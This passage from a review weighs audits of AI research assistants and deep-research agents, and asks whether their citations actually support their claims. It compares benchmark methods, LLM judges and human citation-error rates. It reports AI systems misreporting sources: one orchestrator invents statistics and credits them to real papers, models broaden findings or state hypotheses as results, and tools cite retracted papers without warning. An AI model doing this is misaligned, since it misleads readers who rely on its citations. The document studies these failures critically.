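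Two or more experts graded 40 of the statements and agreed on 31 (77.5%). Disagreeing on the other nine is a lot for a yes-or-no question about support. But random grading mistakes would normally narrow the measured gap between the two sources, so they are unlikely to have produced WikiCrow's lead.

The exact error rates are less certain. An earlier study by FutureHouse reported fewer unsupported statements for both WikiCrow and Wikipedia, but it used only single sentences with one source. The rates also depend on the pairing rule. The researchers concluded that 10 of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements either probably had support in another source in the article or had a citation that was too broad, such as a link to a whole database. SourceCheckup's rule would have passed some of these. If it had passed all ten, WikiCrow's rate would have fallen from 13.5% to 7.6%. Passing Wikipedia's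 statements of the same kinds would have lowered its rate from 24.9% to 15.4%.

On this task, "superhuman" in the title means only that PaperQA2 did better than Wikipedia's articles on genes, which volunteers write and many people edit. A review article by specialists in the gene would be a much harder comparison.

### Elicit, Consensus and other commercial assistants

Researchers can also pay for literature assistants such as Elicit, Consensus, Scite, Scopus AI, SciSpace and Undermind. Few independent auditors, if any, seem to have checked these products' answers against the text of the papers they cite.

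Other kinds of evaluation are easier to find, but they measure different things. The reference checks described earlier, in which SciSpace, Elicit and OpenEvidence did well, tested the references themselves, not whether they supported the text. When librarians try out a tool with a few searches, as Ettien and colleagues did with chatbots on a larger scale, they usually look at which papers it returns. A vendor's own accuracy figure could count as a check of support only if the vendor reports who judged the claims, what the judges read and what denominator was used.

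Skarlinski and colleagues, who developed a rival product, tested Elicit on their own multiple-choice questions about biology papers. The test measured whether Elicit gave the right answer, not whether its citations supported what it wrote. They also had to leave out the last 101 questions, because Elicit's algorithm had apparently changed and over 90% of its answers were now "unsure". Asai and colleagues couldn't score the citations of Perplexity Pro, a paid search assistant, because its interface didn't show which passage each one relied on.

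The nearest independent evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, which tested two coding agents and Google's NotebookLM, an assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. The researchers gave each tool all 102 articles on the weather pattern, so access was not a problem. Two specialists who didn't know which tool had written which synthesis found all three largely accurate, but with little insight. When the tools rated how important the topic was in each article, however, they classed 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A tool that makes this mistake in a review could cite a paper as a study of something it only mentions.

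Checking claims by hand takes time and money. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. Skarlinski and colleagues paid their graders $10 to $20 per statement. At that rate, grading SourceCheckup's 40,000 pairs would have cost at least $400,000. Grading 200 statements from each of the six commercial assistants would cost only $12,000 to $24,000, so expense alone doesn't explain why nobody seems to have done it.

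## Whether deep-research reports are supported by their sources

A deep-research report can contain more than a hundred cited claims, too many for most readers to check. Auditors have mostly used LLM judges to check the claims, which makes large audits practical but introduces errors. The results of three such audits vary widely. In one, 14 of 16 systems had a citation accuracy between 74% and 94%. Another reported a range of 40–80%, and a third found factual support for only 39–77% of the claims from leading models. The audits tested different systems and counted differently, and the differences in counting seem to matter at least as much.

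### DeepResearch Bench

For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. They used a model to pick out the 44,019 that needed deep research and sort them into 22 subjects. Experts then wrote 100 tasks with roughly the same mix of subjects, half in English and half in Chinese. That mix is therefore closer to real demand than in the audits described earlier, although the wording comes from experts rather than users.

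The citation test works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM judge, lists each statement in the report together with the web address cited for it.
2. If several statements with the same address give the same fact, the judge keeps only one.
3. Software fetches the text of each page.
4. The judge decides whether that text supports the statement, yes or no.

A report's accuracy is the share of its pairs that are supported, and a system's score is the average accuracy over the 100 reports. Short reports therefore count as much as long ones. If one report has two pairs, both supported, and another has 100 pairs, 50 of them supported, the average is 75%, although only 52 of the 102 pairs (51%) are supported.

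Du's team collected the reports in April and May 2025. The last column below is an estimate from the other two, and it is rough because the accuracy is an average over reports:

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported pairs per report | Unsupported pairs per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 10 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 | 2 |
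| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | 12 |

Google's agent was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's, but its reports contained about twice as many bad citations because they had so many more citations overall. The two Claude models were ordinary models with a search function rather than deep-research tools, and the researchers limited them to five searches where the settings allowed it.

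Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning and Sonar Reasoning Pro, also ordinary models with search, did far worse than the rest, scoring 48.7% and 39.4%. Part of the reason may be that a report with no citable pairs scores zero. If half of a system's reports had none, it could not score above 50% even with perfect citations in the others. Du and colleagues don't report how many reports had no citable pairs.

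They also don't explain how they counted pages that failed to load, which could greatly affect the result for Google's agent. When Rao and colleagues later tested links from the benchmark's stored answers, 18.5% of that agent's links did not resolve, close to its 18.6% failure rate in the citation test. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one test counted links and the other counted pairs, and some pages will have disappeared between the two tests. But if the citation test treated a missing page as a lack of support, dead links could account for most of the agent's errors, and the pages that did load would support nearly everything the agent attributed to them.

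The test also takes no account of citation coverage, so a report with ten well-cited sentences and ninety uncited ones would score 100%.

The benchmark gives each report a separate quality score for coverage, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions. The researchers remove the citations before the judge scores the report, so this score can't reflect whether the sources support the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of the 16 systems and the lowest quality score.

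### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) used browser scripts to collect answers to 303 questions from public websites, including those of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and You.com. The results describe these products as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 came from a website about public controversies and leaned towards one answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had supplied the other 135 for an earlier study.

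The audit calculates eight measures. Two concern one-sided and overconfident answers to the debate questions. Four others are the share of statements relevant to the question, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, the share of listed sources that the text never cites, and the share of sources needed to cover all the supported statements. The last two, called accuracy and thoroughness, assess the citations.

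To calculate the last two, the researchers build a pair of grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, they tick a cell if the statement cites the source. In the support grid, an LLM judge ticks a cell if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Then:

citation accuracy = cells ticked in both grids ÷ cells ticked in the citation grid

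citation thoroughness = cells ticked in both grids ÷ cells ticked in the support grid

Suppose a short report on balance classes has four statements and lists three sources:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Cited, supports it | Supports it, not cited | – |
| Statement 2 | Supports it, not cited | Cited, doesn't support it | – |
| Statement 3 | – | – | Cited, supports it |
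| Statement 4 | – | – | – |

Two of the report's three citations are correct, so its accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. The support grid has four ticks, and the report cites two of them, so its thoroughness is 2/4, or 50%. Only statement 4 counts as unsupported, a rate of 25%. Statement 2 has the wrong citation but is not counted as unsupported, because source A, which supports it, is on the list.

Maximising thoroughness can reward unnecessary citations. If five sources all confirm that the classes reduced falls, a report that cites only the best one scores 20% for that statement, while a report that cites all five scores 100%, though few editors would prefer it.

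The results for the longer research modes, and for GPT-5 with ordinary search, were:

| System | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
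| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

The headline range of 40–80% for citation accuracy leaves out the last row and rounds up the one above it. (The text of the paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, which conflicts with the 50.3% in its table.)

About 15% of the web addresses led to a paywall or an error, and the researchers excluded those sources. They asked the judge to choose between full, partial and no support, but the grid has only yes and no, and they don't explain how they counted partial support. In Jeong's audit, counting partial support as full support was enough to raise accuracy from 37% to 84%.

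### Whether 97.5% of Perplexity's statements lacked support

The 97.5% figure for Perplexity appears in both the paper's text and its table, but it is hard to reconcile with the other figures in the same column.

Perplexity's reports averaged 30.1 statements, of which 22.5%, or about seven, were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of these lacked support, only about one report in six contained a relevant statement that a listed source supported. But the reports also averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, so three or four citations per report had a source that did support the statement.

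Both could be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge marked as irrelevant. That seems unlikely, because the judge was told that sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. Averaging over very uneven reports might hide some of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

The browser script may have missed many of Perplexity's sources, and every statement that depended on a missed source would count as unsupported. Du and colleagues found about 31 supported pairs per report from the same product four months earlier, compared with six citations of any kind here. Perplexity may also have changed the product in between, and the questions were different.

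Other figures in the table look wrong too. GPT-5's deep-research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three unrelated measures (relevant statements, necessary sources and thoroughness) and 12.5%, the remainder, on a fourth. For two other systems, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions don't require this.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also mention 80,000 support checks, which is too few to fill in the support grid for every report. GPT-5's reports averaged 141.6 statements and 18.3 sources, so checking every statement against every source would take about 2,600 checks per report, or nearly 800,000 for the 303 reports from that system alone. The researchers must have filled in the grids for far fewer reports, or only in part.

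The individual percentages are therefore weak evidence, and the 97.5% is no evidence about Perplexity. The design is still useful because it is the only one of the three that can distinguish a wrong citation from a claim that no source on the list supports.

### "Cited but Not Verified"

Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers built one research agent and ran it with 14 models, rather than testing companies' own deep-research products. They took the queries from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a test of web browsing.

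The leading models all had working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time. Factual support was much lower:

| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Relevant pages | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
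| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

The paper gives the number of queries as 130, but the success rates in the second column don't fit that total, because no whole number out of 130 gives 83.3%, 93.3% or 16.7%. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model probably received 30 queries. In that case, Pixtral Large's 51.4% comes from five reports, and a gap of a few points between two models means little.

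Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5.

Retrieval by similarity may explain the gap between relevance and support. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that it finds pages that mention the same things as the claim. A search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom will also return papers in which the treatment failed, because they use the same words. An agent that cites whatever the search returns will cite relevant sources that often don't support its claims. Rasheed's team based this argument on how retrieval works and didn't test it on these systems.

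How the study scored support could also explain part of the gap. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but the evidence for a specific figure may come much later. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether the same limit applied to the factual support judge. If it did, a report that correctly quoted a result from page six of a paper would pass on relevance and fail on support.

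### Whether more searching makes citations worse

The same team then varied how many tool calls the agent could make (each search or page visit is one call) and measured factual support at seven settings:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
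| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Citation support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, while link validity and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models misreport their sources when they have too many to combine.

The paper doesn't give the number of queries or citations behind any of these percentages, and those numbers may be very small. At ten calls, Opus 4.6 had 92.3% working links and 74.4% factual support, which would match 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. Its figures at 50 calls would match 48 and 30 out of 49. Larger totals would also fit, so these matches don't prove that the samples were small. But one report contains about 40 to 50 citations, so each row could describe a single report.

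If the percentages are based on few citations, the drop for Opus 4.6 may not be meaningful. Its 80.0% at two calls could be 4 out of 5, and its later 57.9% could be 22 out of 38, a difference that chance would often produce. The drop for GPT-5.4 would be too large to explain this way if the citations were independent, but citations within a report aren't, because one misread source can leave twenty claims unsupported.

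GPT-5.4's score also falls unevenly. It drops 33 points between two and ten calls, only about nine between ten and 100, and another 20 at the last step. The same model scored 47.7% in the main experiment, higher than at any setting above two calls. If the two experiments used similar queries and agents, some of those lower scores probably reflect the particular queries chosen.

An agent with two tool calls will probably also write a shorter report, with simpler claims taken from a couple of pages. Such claims are easier to support. A fairer test would have the agent write about the same claims at each depth, or at least compare reports of similar length. The overload explanation may still be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

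### Why the figures disagree

The audits overlap enough to compare some companies directly, although none of them tested exactly the same version:

| Company | Du and colleagues, April–May 2025 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Onweller and colleagues, published May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% (Deep Research) | 79% (GPT-5 deep research) | 48% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 81% (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) | 50% (Gemini deep research) | 49% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
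| Perplexity | 90% (Deep Research) | 58% (deep research) | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search) | Not tested | 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Differences in the audits' methods probably explain why citations appear to get worse from left to right in the table, even as the models improve. Perplexity came first among the four deep-research agents in the first audit but fell well behind OpenAI in the second, only four months later, and the agents themselves are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

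The unit of counting probably explains much of the third column, because the PricewaterhouseCoopers parser also applies citations to the uncited sentences before them. Suppose a report has 20 citations, each at the end of a sentence that follows one uncited sentence. The sources support 16 of the 20 cited sentences but only 6 of the 20 uncited ones, which the writer never meant to attribute to them. Counting only the cited sentences gives an accuracy of 80%. Counting both kinds gives 22 out of 40, or 55%.

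Backward attribution makes sense because writers often put one citation at the end of a passage. But they also write introductions, transitions and conclusions of their own, and a parser that uses only the citation's position can't distinguish these from sentences the citation is meant to support.

The threshold for failure also differs. Onweller and colleagues instructed their judge to fail any claim it was uncertain about, while Du and colleagues asked theirs whether the page gave enough evidence. Research reports contain many sentences that combine a fact from the source with a mild inference from it, and the two instructions produce different verdicts on them.

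The agents also differed. Companies tune their own deep-research products for this task and may add checks that a general agent lacks, so a model could do worse in the PricewaterhouseCoopers agent than in its maker's product. The questions differed too. A leading question about a public controversy is likely to produce an answer containing arguments, and it is harder to judge whether a page supports an argument than whether it contains a statistic.

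Different measures can also give different results for the same reports. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran Nvidia's AI-Q on 50 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The same judge scored its citation precision at 87.6% but its citation recall, which also counts sentences that lack a citation they need, at only 64.5%.

*DREAM* (2026), a review and redesign of deep-research benchmarks, finds the same confusion across the field, with measures that differ in terminology, scope and implementation. It also separates support from truth. A page can support a false claim, so none of the percentages above measures how much of a report is true.

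These audits' results may not apply to current systems either, because none of the audits tested a model released since mid-2026. No citation audit of the newer tools seems to have been published yet.

### Where the error enters

The audits so far compare a finished report with its sources, so they can show that a claim is unsupported but not how the claim got into the report. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench's leaderboard.

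Each of these systems has several agents. Searchers find pages and condense them, researchers write notes from the searchers' output, and an orchestrator turns everything into a report. AI-Q adds a planner, and another system, MS-Agent, adds a reporter that writes the chapters. A fact may be rewritten three or four times before it reaches the reader.

The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received. If Harlow and Okoye found a 15% reduction in falls, the error could take four forms:

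- *Hallucination*: the notes say 15% and the agent writes 40%.
- *Reliance on uncited material*: the agent repeats a figure that reached it without a source.
- *Missing citation*: the agent writes 15% correctly but drops the reference.
- *Incomplete citation*: the agent combines findings from two papers and cites only one.

When a sentence in the final report is unsupported, the software first tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent worked correctly from its input, the software tests the agent that supplied the input, and so on back through the system. The software reads the page text saved in the system's logs instead of downloading the pages again, so paywalls and deleted pages can't create false errors. This only works for systems with open logs, which rules out the commercial products.

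On 20 tasks, the results were:

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were in the citations. The orchestrator had the right information but didn't keep track of its source. MS-Agent sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of the original source. A reader can't verify a sentence cited that way, but it may well be accurate, so MS-Agent's recall of 28.5% doesn't mean that the other 71.5% of its report was fabricated.

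TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious, because its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to real sources that didn't contain them. The orchestrator runs on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than the ones behind the other two orchestrators. TrajectoryKit's quality score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, which is less surprising given that the benchmark removes citations before scoring quality.

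The 84.7% probably overstates the share of AI-Q's errors that start with the orchestrator, because the method for tracing errors works backward from the end of the chain and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

The earlier stages look worse when each agent is tested separately, whether or not its work reached the final report. AI-Q's researcher made a mistake in 70.8% of the sentences tested, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Agents that handled one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences that summarised all the results of a search. MS-Agent summarises pages one by one, and its error rate at that stage was 0.9%.

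This is better evidence than the search-depth experiment that models make errors when they combine sources, but it isn't conclusive, because the systems also use weaker models for some stages than for others. TrajectoryKit's one-page summaries had errors in 14.9% of sentences, so a small model can make errors even when it works from a single document.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, which raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation, which raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The quality score barely changed. Hirsch and colleagues call the recall gains substantial, but each recall figure has a standard error of three or four points, so a five-point gain on 50 tasks could be partly due to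 chance.

### How well the judges agree with people

All four studies depend on a language model's reading of the source, and they tested that reading in very different ways:

| Study | Judge | Compared with people on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 pairs | Agreed on 96% of pairs that people called supported and 92% of those they called unsupported |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 checks | Correlation of 0.62 |
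| Onweller and colleagues | Not named | 50–100 judgments | No agreement rate reported |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | Same label for 76% (kappa 0.62) |

The first result is the most useful because it reports the two kinds of mistake separately, which an auditor needs to correct a rate for the judge's errors. It is also the best of the four. But the 92% may come from as few as 25 unsupported pairs, and a noticeably less accurate judge could also get 23 of 25 right.

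A correlation is harder to interpret for a yes-or-no question. If the judge and the people each called about half of the pairs supported, a correlation of 0.62 means that they agreed on 81% of them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement and ask readers not to treat the judge's output as ground truth. Their judge, GPT-5, also gave the best overall results to GPT-5's own deep-research mode. Models sometimes favour text from their own family, so a second judge from another company would have been a worthwhile check. (An appendix to the paper names GPT-4 as the judge.)

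The PricewaterhouseCoopers team adjusted its judge after people reviewed some of the judge's decisions, but readers can't tell how often the final version was right. This is a serious gap because the team's claim that the best models fail on a quarter to more than half of their citations depends almost entirely on that judge.

The 76% in the last study came from a harder task, in which the judge had to choose among six labels, such as a missing citation or an incomplete one. Two people who did the same task independently had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, only a little higher than the judge's 0.62 against the final labels they agreed on.

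Developers also sometimes support an automatic evaluation by showing that it agrees with people about which report is better. In *CompareDR* (2026), the evaluator picked the same outcome as people in 69 of 80 comparisons between whole reports. Du and colleagues found that their quality score matched experts' preferences 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched one another. Such agreement does not show that citations were checked accurately, because an evaluator could predict people's preferences perfectly without opening any sources.

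## Misreported findings, and how often human authors make the same error

Most of the support checks described so far give each claim a pass or a fail, so a wrong figure counts the same as a slightly overstated conclusion. Smaller studies have looked at particular ways of misreporting a real, relevant paper. Medical researchers have also counted such errors in human-written papers since 1985, so the AI rates can be compared with human ones.

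### Wrong numbers and untested hypotheses

The simplest misreported finding is a wrong number. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, describes human authors who cited a study as having "42 patients" when it had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. That slip is fairly harmless, but the invented statistics that Hirsch and colleagues found attached to real sources in TrajectoryKit's reports are a much worse case of the same error.

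A model can also report a study's hypothesis as a finding. Ohlsen, Pirkle and colleagues (2025), in *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, found one such error in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about knee injuries. They rewrote 11 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines as patients' questions and put them to both chatbots in April 2025. ChatGPT gave no references. Gemini cited 25 PubMed articles, of which 23 supported its text and one did not. Gemini stated the remaining article's hypothesis as fact, telling the user that an extra procedure on the outer side of the knee makes repeat ligament surgery less likely to fail.

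Ohlsen and colleagues add that this article supported Gemini's claim anyway, because the study did not reject its null hypothesis. That reasoning looks wrong, since a null hypothesis is normally that a treatment makes no difference, and failing to reject it would leave Gemini's claim unsupported. If they meant that the study confirmed what its researchers expected, the claim was right and Gemini had only relied on the wrong sentence. Either one or two citations therefore failed to support the text, depending on what they meant.

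Counting both as errors gives a citation accuracy of 92%. With only 25 citations, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 25%. The paper doesn't describe how the citations were checked, although two reviewers independently compared the answers with the guidelines.

Gemini's answers agreed with only 8 of the 11 recommendations and contradicted two, so good citations didn't guarantee standard advice. According to the paper's text, neither chatbot contradicted a strong recommendation, but its table shows that Gemini's answer disagreed with one, on early reconstruction of a torn ligament.

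### Findings made broader than the study

A trial compared aspirin and enoxaparin for preventing blood clots in patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised it as suggesting that enoxaparin works better after hip or knee replacement, without limiting the claim to osteoarthritis patients. Human authors do this too. One of Mogull's examples is a paper that reported no link between vitamin A levels and cancer, citing a study that had looked only at breast cancer.

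The enoxaparin summary comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

- a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to act

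If a summary's conclusions showed any of these signs and the original's showed none, they counted the summary as an overgeneralisation. These are the results for the newer models, tested in March 2025 on 100 abstracts from medical journals:

| Model | Overgeneralised after a simple request | Overgeneralised when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
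| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The worst rates are higher if we count only the abstracts that a summary could overgeneralise. Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion, which leaves 80, and LLaMA overgeneralised 73 of them (91%).

Asking for accuracy made DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o clearly worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They also tried only one wording of the instruction. Where they could control the models' randomness, setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

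However, these percentages measure how often summaries overgeneralise, not how often they are false. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated with" fewer. That counts as an overgeneralisation, though few citation audits would count it as an error. Another trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA called it "an effective and safe treatment option", which a doctor could reasonably find misleading. The measure treats both summaries the same, so it shows that models tend to broaden findings but not how often this matters.

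### Statements credited to the wrong paper

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* includes an unusually thorough check of quotations. The researchers had three tools read 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, and fill in a database, giving a supporting quotation and page number for each article. A script then searched the PDFs for every quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation.

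All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude's appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for 52 of the 94 it copied exactly.

The tools then wrote syntheses of the same articles, and a specialist had to find and check the quotations by hand. NotebookLM used only two quotations, and both had errors. It credited one to an article by Fery and Faranda, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on their manuscript. It gave the wrong page for the other. Codex quoted nothing. Claude quoted extensively. The specialist checked two of its ten themes and found no wrong quotations.

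A tool can copy a sentence correctly and still misclassify the article it came from. All three tools treated many passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussions. In the syntheses, 61 of the 79 articles that Claude cited mention the plume only in passing, as do 25 of NotebookLM's 41 and 14 of Codex's 27. Some of these citations may be fine, for example if the article describes a relevant storm. But citing an article for a finding that it only repeats credits the wrong researchers. Medical researchers call this a secondary quotation.

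Two other errors would be hard to find by checking one source at a time. One synthesis claimed "absolute consensus" in the literature, although the prompt instructed the tools to describe something as consensus only if the articles demonstrated it. Another described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but in the original 1968 definition it is warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. Several of the articles give the same description as the synthesis, so checking the claim against them would not reveal the error.

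### Retracted papers cited as sound

A summary can match its source and still mislead if the journal has retracted the paper. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of May 2025. Only two of the articles seem to be clinical trials, although the researchers describe them all that way. The others include laboratory studies, surveys and Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism in children.

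For each article, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article. They then asked whether it had been retracted and why. A vague warning, such as calling the article "controversial", counted as wrong.

| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 articles) | Retracted article included in an overview or list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
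| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

According to the abstract, error rates in overviews exceeded 40% "in several tools", but only SciSpace's did, at 53%. Four others were at exactly 40%.

The three tools designed for research did worst at handling retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools use databases that miss recent retractions, but they couldn't confirm this. The researchers also repeated each question, and the rating changed for 19 of Consensus's 75 answers but only 2 of ChatGPT 4's.

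In the right-hand column, a tool that never found the article got the same credit as one that recognised the retraction, so Copilot's low count could simply mean that it found fewer of the articles. The researchers later tested how well the tools could find articles that hadn't been retracted, but they used newer versions of the tools. They also built each prompt from the retracted article's own keywords, which made the article more likely to turn up. The counts therefore don't show how often retracted papers appear in ordinary AI-written reviews.

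### What a check of the abstract would catch

Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts, as a busy reader might. That is enough for some of these errors but not for others:

| Error | Would the abstract reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | Only if the abstract gives the correct figure |
| Hypothesis reported as a result | Usually, because most abstracts state the result |
| Finding made too broad | Often, but some restrictions appear only in the methods section |
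| Statement credited to the wrong paper | Rarely, because the statement could be anywhere in the full text |
| Retracted paper | Only if the copy carries a retraction notice |

Reading the abstract would probably have been enough to catch Gemini's error about knee surgery. Gemini relied on text that began with the label "Hypothesis:", which is typical of an abstract divided into headed parts, where the results normally follow a few lines later. If an article has been retracted, however, an old copy won't show it in either the abstract or the full text, so the reader needs to look up the article's current status, for example in PubMed or the Retraction Watch database.

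### How often human authors misreport their sources

The main evidence on human authors comes from medicine. Researchers there call any statement with a cited source a "quotation", even if it doesn't repeat the source's words, so a quotation is close to a claim-source pair. A major error usually means that the source contradicts the statement, doesn't support it or is unrelated to it. A minor error leaves the main point intact.

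Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that about a quarter of references had an error. Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies, including the original 28, and got a much lower rate:

| Meta-analysis | Rate calculated per | Major errors | Minor errors | All errors |
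|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | Mostly reference | 11.9% | 11.5% | 25.4% |
| Mogull, 2017 | Quotation | About 9% | About 5% | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | Quotation | 8.0% | 7.8% | 16.9% |

(The 2025 total also includes secondary quotations, at 5.3%. The parts don't add up to the total because each comes from a different set of studies.)

The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from counting errors per quotation instead of per reference, not from authors becoming more careful. In the newer data, papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If a paper cites 100 references 156 times and makes 25 errors, its error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the original 28 studies per quotation, they got 17.0%, and they found no trend in the error rate over four decades.

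The human rate could be somewhat higher than 17%. Many of the studies counted only references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations for 22 of them. Those 22 studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the 24 that needed no estimate. Error rates also vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find any rate from 5% to 46%.

Counts of minor errors are the least reliable. In the one study that measured agreement on them separately, the kappa was only 0.26, compared with an average of 0.73 across seven studies that reported agreement on errors in general.

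### Whether AI-written text does worse

By these figures, human medical authors cite accurately about 83% of the time, or 92% if only major errors count. The AI results range from the top of that range to well below it. Gemini reached 92% in the orthopaedic audit and PaperQA2 reached 86% in its articles on genes, while SourceCheckup found that about 30% of statements from an OpenAI model with web search lacked support. But these studies differ too much for a direct ranking.

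The human studies leave out some failures that AI audits often count. The 2015 meta-analysis excluded references that nobody could trace, so a fabricated reference would have dropped out of the calculation. None of the human studies counted statements that needed a source but had none, whereas several AI audits did.

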